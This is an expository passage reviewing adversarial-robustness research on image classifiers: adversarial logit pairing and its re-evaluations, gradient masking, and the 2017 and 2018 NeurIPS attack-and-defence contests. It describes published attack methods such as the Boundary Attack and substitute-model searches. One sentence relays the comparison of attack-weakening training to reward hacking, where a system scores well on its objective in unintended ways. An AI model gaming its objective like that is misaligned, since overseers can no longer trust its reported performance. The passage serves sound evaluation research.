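J(θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))

J is the adversarial training loss, xᵢ is a clean image, and x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version that the training attack found. f(x) is the list of logits, one for each class. D measures how far apart two lists are (Kannan and colleagues used an L2 loss), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6, 1 and 0, and gives the adversarial version 3, 2 and 0. Both images get the right label, but the squared differences between their logits add up to 10, and training lowers that sum. Kannan and colleagues argued that ordinary adversarial training gives the network no signal that the adversarial image is closer to its original than to any other cat picture.

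Kannan and colleagues' main result was for Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. Under white-box attack, the best earlier defence kept 1.5% accuracy, adversarial training without the penalty kept 3.9%, and adversarial logit pairing (ALP) kept 27.9%. ALP's clean accuracy was 72%. They called the ALP result the state of the art on ImageNet. The accuracies under attack come from the most damaging of eight attacks, none of which ran for more than ten steps or moved a pixel value by more than 2/255 per step.

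Ten such steps can change a value by at most 20 brightness levels. The permitted range around each value is 32 levels wide, so a search that starts at a random point near one edge can't reach the other. It also has few steps to spare for correcting a move in the wrong direction.

Transfer attacks left the ALP network with 46.7% accuracy, well above the white-box figure, so the black-box results lacked a familiar sign that the white-box attacks were weak.

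### A longer run of the same attack

Kannan and colleagues released code and trained models in July 2018. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the ImageNet model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), published the same month. They kept the original threat model, with full white-box access, a budget of 16/255 and a randomly chosen wrong label as the target. The released evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

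Accuracy fell to 0.6%, from the claimed 27.9%. The network gave the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of images. An untargeted version of the attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, close to the roughly 0% of an undefended network at this budget. The attackers only needed to run more steps, without using a substitute gradient or averaging over random draws.

To see why the short attack had failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images. They moved each image by varying amounts in two directions, one set by the signs of the gradient and one random. Around some images, the ALP network had a lower loss close to the original and a bumpier loss surface than an undefended network. Gradient steps on such a surface can stall on a small rise or follow a slope that soon changes direction. When they traced attacks step by step, they found that PGD generally needed more steps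 against the ALP network but still succeeded.

The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different networks. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the re-evaluation's result privately but said that their published numbers came from models they had not released. According to the re-evaluation's code page, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the tested network was a ResNet-v2-50 for images of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas the headline figure came from an Inception-v3. The tested network's training also differed from the recommended recipe, because J covered only clean images and adversarial images were used only in the penalty. The test shows that the released model is not robust. It also shows that a ten-step attack was too weak to support the claim for the unreleased models, but it does not measure their accuracy under a stronger attack.

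### Targeted attacks and what they leave out

The ImageNet claim covered only targeted attacks. The attacker had to make the network predict either a random label or the label to which it had assigned the lowest probability. Kannan and colleagues also used targeted attacks in training. They cited Athalye and colleagues, who recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one dog breed to a similar one.

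Engstrom and colleagues objected that this advice was for people testing attacks. A successful targeted attack is strong evidence against a defence because such attacks are harder, but for the same reason a failed one is only weak evidence that the defence works. An attacker who can't make a network label a terrier as a fire engine may still be able to make it label the terrier as a spaniel. Robust accuracy, as usually defined, counts the spaniel label as an error, so even a perfectly executed targeted test can overstate robust accuracy.

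They also thought that using targeted attacks harmed training. The min-max formula requires finding the change to the input that most raises the loss on the correct label. A targeted attack does not look for that change, so the network may never train on its worst errors.

### Ten thousand random starts

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more of the methods that Kannan and colleagues had proposed. Two of these, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, were substitutes for adversarial training that need less computation because they don't run an attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of two random clean images, usually from different classes, more similar, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both also add random noise to the training images. Kannan and colleagues had reported 86.4%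 accuracy under PGD for logit squeezing on MNIST, against 93.2% for adversarial training, and hoped that such methods would lead to defences that were "essentially free".

Mosbach and colleagues trained their own versions and first searched for the most damaging step size and number of steps. They then ran PGD from many random starting points and counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded. On MNIST (ε = 0.3), the strongest attack used 200 steps and 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it used 400 steps and 100 starts, with ε = 16/255. This ε is twice the value Athalye and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, which helps explain why even adversarial training does badly here. The Tiny ImageNet attacks were targeted and the others untargeted.

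Each cell gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, first under PGD with default settings and then under the strongest attack.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0.0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, with J on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
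| Adversarial training, half the images clean | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
| The same with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial training, no clean images | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| The same with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

The two methods that require little compute lost nearly all their apparent robustness. For logit squeezing on MNIST, using more and much larger steps reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and adding extra starts reduced it to 5.0%. On some images, almost every run stalled at a low loss, and only a few starts reached a high one. If one start in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, 100 runs find one about 10% of the time, and 10,000 runs almost always do. The 100 starts used on the two harder datasets may therefore have missed some adversarial examples.

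Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from how the loss responds to small random changes in the input. It cut the accuracy of the MNIST model trained with logit squeezing to 54.1%. SPSA was stronger than the default white-box attack, which is a sign of gradient masking, but the accuracy it measured was still more than ten times too high.

ALP did better. Combined with adversarial training on half-clean batches, it kept a small advantage on all three datasets, the largest being 4.1 percentage points on Tiny ImageNet. When all the training images were adversarial, ALP made no clear difference on Tiny ImageNet (a change of two images in 1,000) and slightly lowered accuracy on the other two datasets. When J was computed on clean images only, as in the model that Engstrom and colleagues had tested, ALP seemed to work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but collapsed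 on Tiny ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues had also released a model of this kind, fine-tuned for Tiny ImageNet, and its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from further distortion of the loss surface.

Results on Tiny ImageNet give mixed support to the objection about targeted training. When half of each batch was clean images and no logit pairing was used, switching from targeted to untargeted training attacks raised adversarial accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9%. Without clean images, the same switch lowered adversarial accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5% and clean accuracy from 41.2% to 19.6%.

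### Masking that training produces

None of these networks masks its gradients by design, so any masking must come from the trained weights. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, offer a useful way to describe the problem. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as

obscurity = average loss under the worst permitted changes − average loss under the changes the attack finds

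A trainer can't compute the first term, so adversarial training lowers the second. If training does this by making the training attack fail, obscurity grows and the first term may not improve.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already reported this outcome for training against single-step attacks. A single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on an ordinary Inception-v3 network, but only 7% on a version trained against the single-step attack. The average gradient size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradients had not vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions. The single-step examples also became weaker in general. Inception-v4, another undefended network, had an error rate of 39.2% on examples computed on the ordinary network and 31.1% on those computed on the trained one. Training had degraded the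 attack, which Tramèr and colleagues compared to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

The pairing penalty allows the same outcome because it compares the clean image's logits only with those at the point where the training attack stops. If the loss has a small bump just beside the original image and a high peak near the edge of the budget, the attack can climb the bump and stay there. If the logits at the bump differ from the clean ones by 0.2, the squared penalty is 0.04. At the peak they might differ by 6, for a penalty of 36, but the trainer never computes that value. Training can therefore keep the bump with almost no penalty, and it can't flatten the peak until the attack finds it.

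A loss on the correct label at x̃ᵢ has the same weakness, and adversarial training with PGD seems to avoid the problem because its attack is strong enough. Uesato and colleagues looked for hidden masking in such a network for CIFAR-10 and found that SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. But comparing logits with other logits, instead of with the label, may make it easier for a network to overfit to its training attack, as Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) suspect in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, a study of a later method with a loss similar to that of logit pairing.

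This account fits the released ALP models, which had high accuracy under short attacks and low accuracy under long ones, although neither re-evaluation traced how the models' loss surfaces changed during training. It can't explain clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, because those methods don't use an attack during training that could be weakened. Mosbach and colleagues' plots show that these networks' loss surfaces can contain many local maxima, but not why the penalties create them.

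### What became of the claim

Kannan and colleagues warned in their paper that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might succeed. After the re-evaluation, Engstrom and colleagues reported that Kannan's group was investigating the unreleased models.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, December 2018) still listed the 27.9% figure as the previous state of the art. Their adversarial training, with no pairing term, kept 49.7% accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-101 and 52.5% with a ResNet-152, under ten-step targeted PGD at about the same perturbation budget. They trained on 128 GPUs, with 30 attack steps per batch and no clean images. The networks and training set-ups differed too much to isolate the effect of pairing, but the result suggests that the 3.9% Kannan and colleagues measured for adversarial training was due more to their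 implementation than to a limit of the method. Xie and colleagues also trained with targeted attacks, so training with them does not by itself prevent robustness to targeted PGD.

Work on logit pairing continued for a while. The organisers of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge used it as a baseline, and *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) proposed a version that separates pairing logits from limiting their size, again claiming to beat the state of the art against PGD-based attacks on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Li and colleagues described logit pairing as "an abandoned approach" because of its link to gradient masking.

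## The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: rules and results

Researchers re-evaluated logit pairing after it was published, having picked that particular method to attack. The Adversarial Vision Challenge let attackers and defenders respond to each other while the contest was still running. It ran from 18 July to 1 November 2018 as part of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and NeurIPS (2018) lists the winners' talks for 7 December. The organisers came from the University of Tübingen, Google Brain, Pennsylvania State University and EPFL, a Swiss technical university. They included Nicolas Papernot, a co-inventor of defensive distillation, and Alexey Kurakin, a co-inventor of ALP. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules, results and winning teams.

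A contest the year before had given attackers no access to the models, so they had to prepare images that might fool many models at once. The Robust Vision Benchmark, a standing test run by three of the organisers, gave attackers confidence scores and gradients. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the proposal by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), proposed a level of access between these two. They argued that generic transfer attacks are much easier to resist than attacks on a specific model, and that full access is not a realistic security scenario. They were also concerned about gradient masking, which they blamed for many failed attacks. Masking gives no direct protection against an attacker who sees only labels.

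### Tracks and rules

The contest had three tracks. In the robust model track, teams submitted an image classifier. In the untargeted and targeted attack tracks, they submitted a program that looks for the smallest change to an image that fools a classifier. The contest measured changes by their L2 norm and set no perturbation budget.

The classifiers had to sort colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into 200 classes. Teams could train on Tiny ImageNet, which contains 100,000 such images. The organisers chose it because they thought that full ImageNet would require too much computing power and that CIFAR-10 images were often hard even for people to recognise. They collected new photographs for testing, released 500 of them for development and kept the rest secret until the contest ended.

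For each test image, an attack program could send the classifier up to 1,000 images of its own making and received only a label for each. Other rules limited what the classifiers could do:

- A classifier had to give the same label every time it received the same image. This excluded randomised defences such as SAP and random resizing.
- It had to treat each image separately, with no memory of earlier ones. Otherwise a defender could have stored the unmodified image at the start of an attack and recognised altered copies of it later.
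- It had to process an image within 40 milliseconds on a K80, a graphics card of the time. This left little time for a long purification loop.
- Any valid image that it failed to label counted as an adversarial example, so a defender gained nothing by rejecting suspicious inputs.

Attack programs had 900 seconds to process each batch of ten images. The slowest permitted classifier would take 400 seconds to answer all 10,000 queries, leaving at least 500 seconds for other computation, such as finding gradients on substitute models.

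### Scoring

Let s be a test image, m a classifier and a an attack, and let ŝₐ(s, m) be the adversarial example that a finds for s on m. A₅ is the set of the five best attacks and M₅ the set of the five best classifiers. The scores are

d(s, m) = min over a in A₅ of ‖s − ŝₐ(s, m)‖₂

ModelScore(m) = median over s of d(s, m)

AttackScore(a) = median over s and over m in M₅ of ‖s − ŝₐ(s, m)‖₂

Defenders aimed for a high score, and attackers tried to lower it. Only untargeted attacks counted towards a classifier's score. The first formula takes the minimum across attacks separately for each image, as Goodfellow had recommended.

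If an attack failed, the organisers recorded the distance from the image to a uniform grey one. If the classifier mislabelled the unmodified image, they recorded a distance of zero, according to *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), a page on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest.

Suppose a classifier is tested on five images. It mislabels one before any attack, so that image's distance is 0. The smallest changes found for the other four have lengths of 0.8, 1.9, 2.6 and 7.0. The score is the median of the five distances, 1.9, and doubling the largest distance would not change it. The organisers chose the median so that a few extreme images could not decide the result.

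The score is also the L2 perturbation size at which a classifier's measured robust accuracy is about 50%. If a classifier scores 1.9, the five attacks found adversarial perturbations with an L2 norm of 1.9 or less for about half of the images. Like measured robust accuracy, the score is only an upper bound on the true value.

Clean accuracy strongly affects the score under this formula. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% gets a zero on 200 of 500 images, so the median falls at about the 50th most vulnerable of the 300 images it classifies correctly. A team could raise its score by making those vulnerable images harder to attack or by classifying more unmodified images correctly. A classifier that mislabelled more than half of the unmodified images would score zero, however robust it was on the rest.

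### Elimination rounds

Running every attack against every classifier on every image would have taken too much computation. In the organisers' example, testing 100 attacks against 100 classifiers on 200 images, with 1,000 queries for each combination, would require 2 billion queries. At 40 milliseconds per query, this would take one graphics card up to 925 days.

The organisers therefore used elimination rounds. They first ran every attack against every classifier on only 10 images and kept the better half of each group. They then ran the remaining pairs on 20 images and halved each group again. They repeated this until ten attacks and ten classifiers were left, and ran those against each other on all 200 secret images to find the top five of each. In their example, this reduced the running time to at most 82 days.

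Ten images give a rough estimate. A classifier with a clean accuracy of 60% has about a one-in-six chance of mislabelling at least six of ten randomly chosen images, which would give it a score of zero. But all the entries were tested on the same ten images, so a difficult set would have lowered the other entries' scores too, and an entry only had to score in the top half.

The organisers ran this procedure twice during the contest, although they had proposed updating the top five every two weeks. Between these rounds, they tested each new submission against the current top five opponents on 200 validation images. A team could submit up to five entries per track in 24 hours, so it could repeatedly adjust an entry to do well against those opponents and images.

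For the final, the organisers used the same elimination procedure with 500 secret images that had not appeared in any earlier round. They put the total number of secret test images at 600, which is too few for the three rounds they describe. They acknowledged that the scoring was circular, since it judged attacks by how well they did against the best classifiers, and classifiers by how well they did against the best attacks. They thought this did not affect the final, because they tested every classifier against every attack. With elimination, though, they tested many of those pairs on only ten images.

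### How an attack can work from labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had introduced the Boundary Attack, which the organisers supplied to entrants as a baseline. Unlike PGD, the Boundary Attack starts at an image that already has a wrong label and moves towards the original while keeping the label wrong. It works as follows:

1. Find a starting image that the classifier mislabels. For an untargeted attack this can be random noise, and for a targeted attack it can be any picture from the target class.
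2. Draw a small random change and adjust it so that the new image is as far from the original as the current one. This is a sideways step on a sphere around the original.
3. Query the classifier. If it now gives the correct label, discard the step and draw another.
4. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if its label is also wrong.
5. Repeat until no further progress is possible or the queries run out.

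An image with only two pixel values illustrates this. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the classifier gives a wrong label whenever the first value is above 1. (Negative values are allowed here for simplicity.) The attack starts at (3, 4), a distance of 5 from the original. It rejects a sideways step to (0, 5) because that would restore the correct label. It accepts a sideways step to (4, 3), where the label is still wrong, and then moves 10% of the way towards the original, reaching (3.6, 2.7) at a distance of 4.5. Further steps bring the image close to (1, 0), the point on the boundary nearest to the original.

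The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. Close up, a smooth boundary is nearly flat, so about half of small sideways steps from a point on it stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the attack shortens its sideways steps. It adjusts the steps towards the original in a similar way and stops when they are close to zero.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge compared the label-only attack with gradient-based attacks on undefended networks. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the label-only attack's adversarial images had a median squared L2 distance per colour value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ from the originals. The distance was 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool, another iterative gradient attack. The label-only attack was about as good as attacks with full access to the network, but it needed far more computation. It queried ResNet-50 about 1.2 million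 times per image on average, while Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 forward passes and 16,000 backward passes.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge also tested defensive distillation, and the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples for distilled networks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 despite the masking. Measured by L2 norm, the changes to the images were about 8% larger than for an ordinary network on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. They called the sizes "fairly similar", which describes MNIST better than CIFAR-10.

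The contest allowed 1,000 queries, less than a thousandth of the number the attack had used on ResNet-50. An attacker can stop well before the search converges, but 1,000 is still few. In one targeted example from the original paper, the attack needed about 10,000 queries to turn a picture of a dalmatian into one that people would clearly see as a cat but the network still labelled a dalmatian. Researchers have continued to look for more efficient methods. *ADBA* (2024) presents a decision-based attack that outperformed four leading ones on six ImageNet models with a small number of queries.

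### The leading attacks

The three tracks together received well over 3,000 submissions. Two teams finished in the top three of every track.

| Track | Participants | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 352 | Petuum-CMU | Wilson | JeromeR |
| Untargeted attack | 96 | JeromeR | csy530216 | Petuum-CMU |
| Targeted attack | 63 | Petuum-CMU | ttbrunner | JeromeR |

Most of the leading attackers used substitute models to reduce the number of queries they needed. They took a promising direction from a substitute's gradient, then queried the real target to find how far to move in that direction or to improve the result with a search along the decision boundary.

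JeromeR, the team of Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, won the untargeted track with eleven substitute models. Five had ordinary training, four had adversarial training, and two had ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks. The team ran two gradient attacks on each substitute, which gave 22 directions. For each direction g, scaled to length 1, their program queried the target at x + λg with increasing values of λ until the label changed, then used binary search to narrow down the value at which it changed.

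If the program tries λ = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the label first changes at 4, the crossing lies between 2 and 4, and four more queries narrow it to an interval of 0.125. At eight queries per direction, all 22 directions would take 176 queries, leaving over 800. The program used the remaining queries for a Boundary Attack that started from the closest adversarial example. In the targeted track, the same directional search often found no adversarial example, and the program then submitted a training image from the target class.

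One of the team's two gradient attacks, DDN, was new. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) designed it to find small L2 changes quickly, and described it in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. After each gradient step, DDN rescales the change to a chosen length, which it reduces if the model already misclassifies the current image and increases if not. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took less than ten minutes, compared with over 35 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack. This made DDN fast enough to use during adversarial training.

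Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who entered as csy530216, came second in the untargeted track with a more efficient boundary search. They started from an adversarial example computed on the organisers' own baseline, a ResNet-50 trained with logit pairing. A contest image has 12,288 colour values, and random steps in so many dimensions are rarely useful. So Cheng and Dong drew random noise for a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, enlarged it smoothly to 40 by 40, and surrounded it with zeros to fill the image. This reduced the search to 300 numbers and concentrated the changes where they expected the main object to be. After each successful step, their program also increased the chance of further steps in similar directions.

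The runner-up in the targeted track, ttbrunner, also changed how the Boundary Attack draws its random steps. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, replaced independent noise in each pixel with Perlin noise, a smooth pattern from computer graphics. They reasoned that many successful defences in the previous year's contest had filtered out fine-grained noise, so broader patterns might get through. They then mixed each random direction η with a direction η′ from a substitute's gradient:

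η_biased = (1 − w) · η + w · η′

Both directions run along the sphere, and w sets the weight given to the substitute's gradient. With w = 1, the attack would follow only the substitute's gradient. The team used w = 0.5 so that a poor substitute would slow the search without stopping it. Against the top five classifiers, the plain Boundary Attack reached a median distance of 20.2 in the targeted setting. Perlin noise reduced this to 15.1, and adding the substitute's gradients reduced it to 9.5.

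Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, won the targeted track without a boundary search, judging by its published algorithm. The team ran three gradient attacks on a substitute model, tried the resulting images on the target and kept the successful one closest to the original image. The substitute was an average of two adversarially trained networks in the targeted track and a single one in the untargeted track. A good substitute could therefore be enough to win even when the attacker used the target only to check the results.

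Several entrants concluded that adversarially trained substitutes transfer better. In an example from Rony and Hafemann with an adversarially trained target, the gradient from an adversarially trained substitute reached the target's boundary with a much smaller change than the gradient from an ordinary one. Petuum-CMU reported that a substitute needs both good clean accuracy and good robust accuracy. Brunner and colleagues' experiments also fit this view, though less directly. In the contest, where one of their two substitutes was adversarially trained, adding gradients to Perlin noise reduced the median change by 37%. In a separate ImageNet test with an ordinary substitute, doing so raised the success rate after 15,000 queries only from 57% to 60%. The datasets and targets also differed, so the training of the substitute may not explain the whole difference.

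Brunner and colleagues also tried random guessing in the untargeted track. Their program added random patterns to the image and made them fainter whenever the model misclassified the result. The median distance from the original image was 11.15 with independent noise in each pixel and 4.28 with Perlin noise. They had meant this as a dummy entry, but it was good enough for the top ten.

The leaderboard on AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) lists the five best scores as 1.600, 1.639, 2.124, 2.224 and 2.293, without the teams' names. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these distances suggest, a change of length 1.6 spread evenly over the image would move each colour value by about 1.4% of the range. An image whose values all differ from mid-grey by a quarter of the range would be at a distance of about 28 from a uniform grey image. The best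 attacks therefore scored far below the penalty for failure, and the top two were well ahead of the rest.

### The leading defences

All three winning defences used adversarial training, and two of them combined several networks. None of the teams described a random layer, rounding step or purification loop like those that had failed in the ICLR defences.

Petuum-CMU won with a training method called TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's output on a clean image and its output on a nearby adversarial one. The team separately trained three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, added their logits with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and chose the class with the highest total. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) reported in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that the entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The official score uses the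 median instead.

Wilson was a team of three researchers at Tsinghua University, Xuefei Ning, Wenshuo Li and Yu Wang. They trained their network on PGD examples computed on the network itself and on examples computed in advance on other networks. For the second kind, they followed another network's gradients and stopped as soon as an adversarially trained network mislabelled the image. Images that were harder to attack therefore received larger changes. The team considered this early stopping important because examples made without it had not improved performance.

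They also tried training several networks together. One network received an adversarial image while the others received the clean version, and a penalty pushed the first network's probabilities towards the average of the others'. This gave promising results on CIFAR-10 but only a marginal gain on Tiny ImageNet. Their final entry combined two ResNet-18 networks with an Inception-V4. The team said the combination mainly improved accuracy on clean images, which adversarial training had lowered. This helped because the contest gave a zero for every mislabelled clean image.

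JeromeR's third-placed defence was a single ResNeXt-50 pretrained on full ImageNet. The team trained it for nine more epochs on Tiny ImageNet, using only adversarial images generated by the DDN attack. Unlike PGD, DDN searches for the nearest image that the network misclassifies, which is close to what the contest measured. The team also limited the L2 norm of each training perturbation to 2.0.

Petuum-CMU and JeromeR each used the same kind of adversarial training for their defences and for some or all of their substitute models. Both teams also placed in the top five of the untargeted attack track, so their defences had to withstand their own attacks.

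### The comparison after the contest

The organisers later used three groups of attacks to test the three winning defences and two of their own baselines, an ordinary ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 trained with logit pairing. The first group contained the five baseline attacks from the start of the contest: two that add simple random noise, a shortened Boundary Attack, and a single-step and an iterative transfer attack. The second contained the five best untargeted attacks from the final. Attacks in both groups could use only the model's labels and a limited number of queries. The third group contained four gradient-based attacks with full white-box access, which no entrant had been allowed to use against another team's classifier.

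The winning defences were substantially more robust than the baselines against both groups of label-only attacks. The organisers found that this improvement carried over to white-box attacks only "to a small extent", so the contest score had overstated the winners' advantage against an attacker with full access. Even the white-box results may overstate robustness, because the organisers did not describe any of the four gradient-based attacks as adapted to a particular defence.

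The attacks also improved. With 1,000 queries per image, the winning attacks came much closer to matching the white-box attacks than the baseline attacks had. A defence evaluated only against the baselines would have looked considerably more robust than it did by the end of the contest.

The organisers also printed the smallest changes that the five best untargeted attacks found for three example photographs. The changes to a lighthouse and a bus were clearly visible but would not mislead a person. The changes to a parking meter were hard to see, even those that fooled the winning defences. Targeted attacks needed substantially larger changes, some of which contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as dog faces or pieces of pizza.

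## What a competition win shows about the state of the art

A year before the Adversarial Vision Challenge, Google Brain organised a similar contest at the same conference, then called NIPS. In such a contest, independent teams build the attacks and want them to succeed. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organisers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), describe such a test as less conclusive than a proof, but much closer to a real security problem than a test by the defence's own inventors.

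The two leading defences of 2017 did well against more than a hundred attacks. Within about six months, researchers with full access to them had reduced the defences' accuracy to 1% or less.

### Attacks without queries

In the 2017 contest, an attack program received a clean image and a perturbation budget and had to return an altered image without querying the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers picked an L-infinity budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They used 5,000 new photographs that fitted ImageNet's classes. The final had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, and every defence had to classify the images from every attack.

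TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won both attack tracks with transfer attacks. The team argued that a single gradient step is often too weak, while an attack with many steps can fit its substitute so closely that the result fools no other network. Its attack therefore keeps a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ℓ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ℓ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The team used μ = 1 in the untargeted track, which gives earlier gradients as much weight as the latest one, so a direction that appears at only one step has little effect. They ran ten steps against the averaged logits of eight networks, and the resulting images fooled the defences 78% of the time on average. Targeted attacks were much harder without queries, and the winning score in that track was 40%.

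TSAIL also won the defence track, with a network that tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Fangzhou Liao and other members of the team described it in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Given an altered image x̃, the denoiser D estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, which gives a cleaned image x̂ = x̃ − D(x̃). The obvious way to train D is to make x̂ match the clean image x pixel by pixel. But a small difference in pixels can become a large difference inside a classifier, which is why adversarial examples work in the first place. The team instead minimised

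‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖₁

Here fₗ is the list of activations at a late layer of the classifier. For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four networks, using images from 14 kinds of attack, and averaged the four sets of logits.

The second-place defence, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, randomly resized and padded images before passing them to a network trained with ensemble adversarial training.

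### An average over 145 attacks

The organisers scored each defence by its average accuracy over all attacks and images. They excluded attacks that failed to process every image, and the published totals imply that 145 attacks counted. After the contest, they calculated each defence's accuracy under the one attack that lowered it most.

| Final rank | Defence or team | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the most damaging attack |
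|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (denoiser) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline (ensemble adversarial training) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

One attack made the winning defence mislabel 88% of the images. It was one of 145 attacks, so it lowered the defence's average accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.3%. At least 54 of the 145 attacks were targeted, and Kurakin and colleagues noted that these were much weaker than the untargeted ones. Each weak attack raised the average of any defence that resisted it.

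Robust accuracy means accuracy under the worst-case attack, so the contest's data put the winner's robust accuracy at no more than 11.8% for this mix of budgets. Accuracy calculated from the worst result for each image, as Goodfellow recommended the following year, could not have been higher. If the organisers had ranked the defences by accuracy under their most damaging attack, the entry in 24th place would have won.

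### The 2017 winners under white-box attack

Uesato and colleagues tested the denoiser with a budget of 2/255, half the smallest budget in the contest. They first repeated its inventors' "white-box" test, which computes adversarial examples on the classifier alone and then passes them through the denoiser. The defended network kept 75% accuracy. They then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, and accuracy fell to 0%.

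In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) obtained the same result with the inventors' released code. At a perturbation size of 4/255, unmodified PGD reduced accuracy to 0%, and every targeted attack succeeded.

The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, and attackers could have used its gradients. It appeared strong because the tests didn't compute them. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had reported a similar weakness on MNIST in 2014. In their experiments, a cleaning network protected a classifier from attacks that ignored the cleaning network, but the combined system was more vulnerable than the classifier alone when attacked as a whole.

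Random resizing and padding did little better. Uesato and colleagues measured 36% accuracy under its inventors' own attack, which used 21 fixed resizing and padding patterns, again with a perturbation limit of 2/255. When they drew new patterns at each gradient step, accuracy fell to about 1%. In the study of the ICLR defences, the same method had reduced accuracy to 0.0% with a larger perturbation limit.

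None of these tests used the full contest entries. Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested each method without any other defences its inventors had combined it with, and the denoiser's contest entry averaged four defended networks. The full entries may have been somewhat more robust. But an average of four differentiable networks is also differentiable, so an attacker could run PGD on it without any new technique.

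Uesato and colleagues still credited both methods with real progress against black-box attackers who don't know which defence they face. Athalye and Carlini saw little value in that progress. Carlini had defined such "oblivious" attackers in earlier work only to show that some defences fail even against them. The two argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Even in the black-box setting, the attacker may know which defence is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

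### The dispute over access

The 2018 organisers also wanted attacks on specific models, but they gave attackers only labels. Brendel and colleagues called gradients and confidence scores "easily masked and thus rarely useful" and pointed out that real systems such as self-driving cars reveal neither.

This reasoning suits a contest well, because the organisers have to run fixed attack programs against many unfamiliar classifiers and nobody can design a new attack for each one. If the programs followed gradients, a team could rise in the ranking by masking its classifier's gradients, but a label-only attack removes that incentive.

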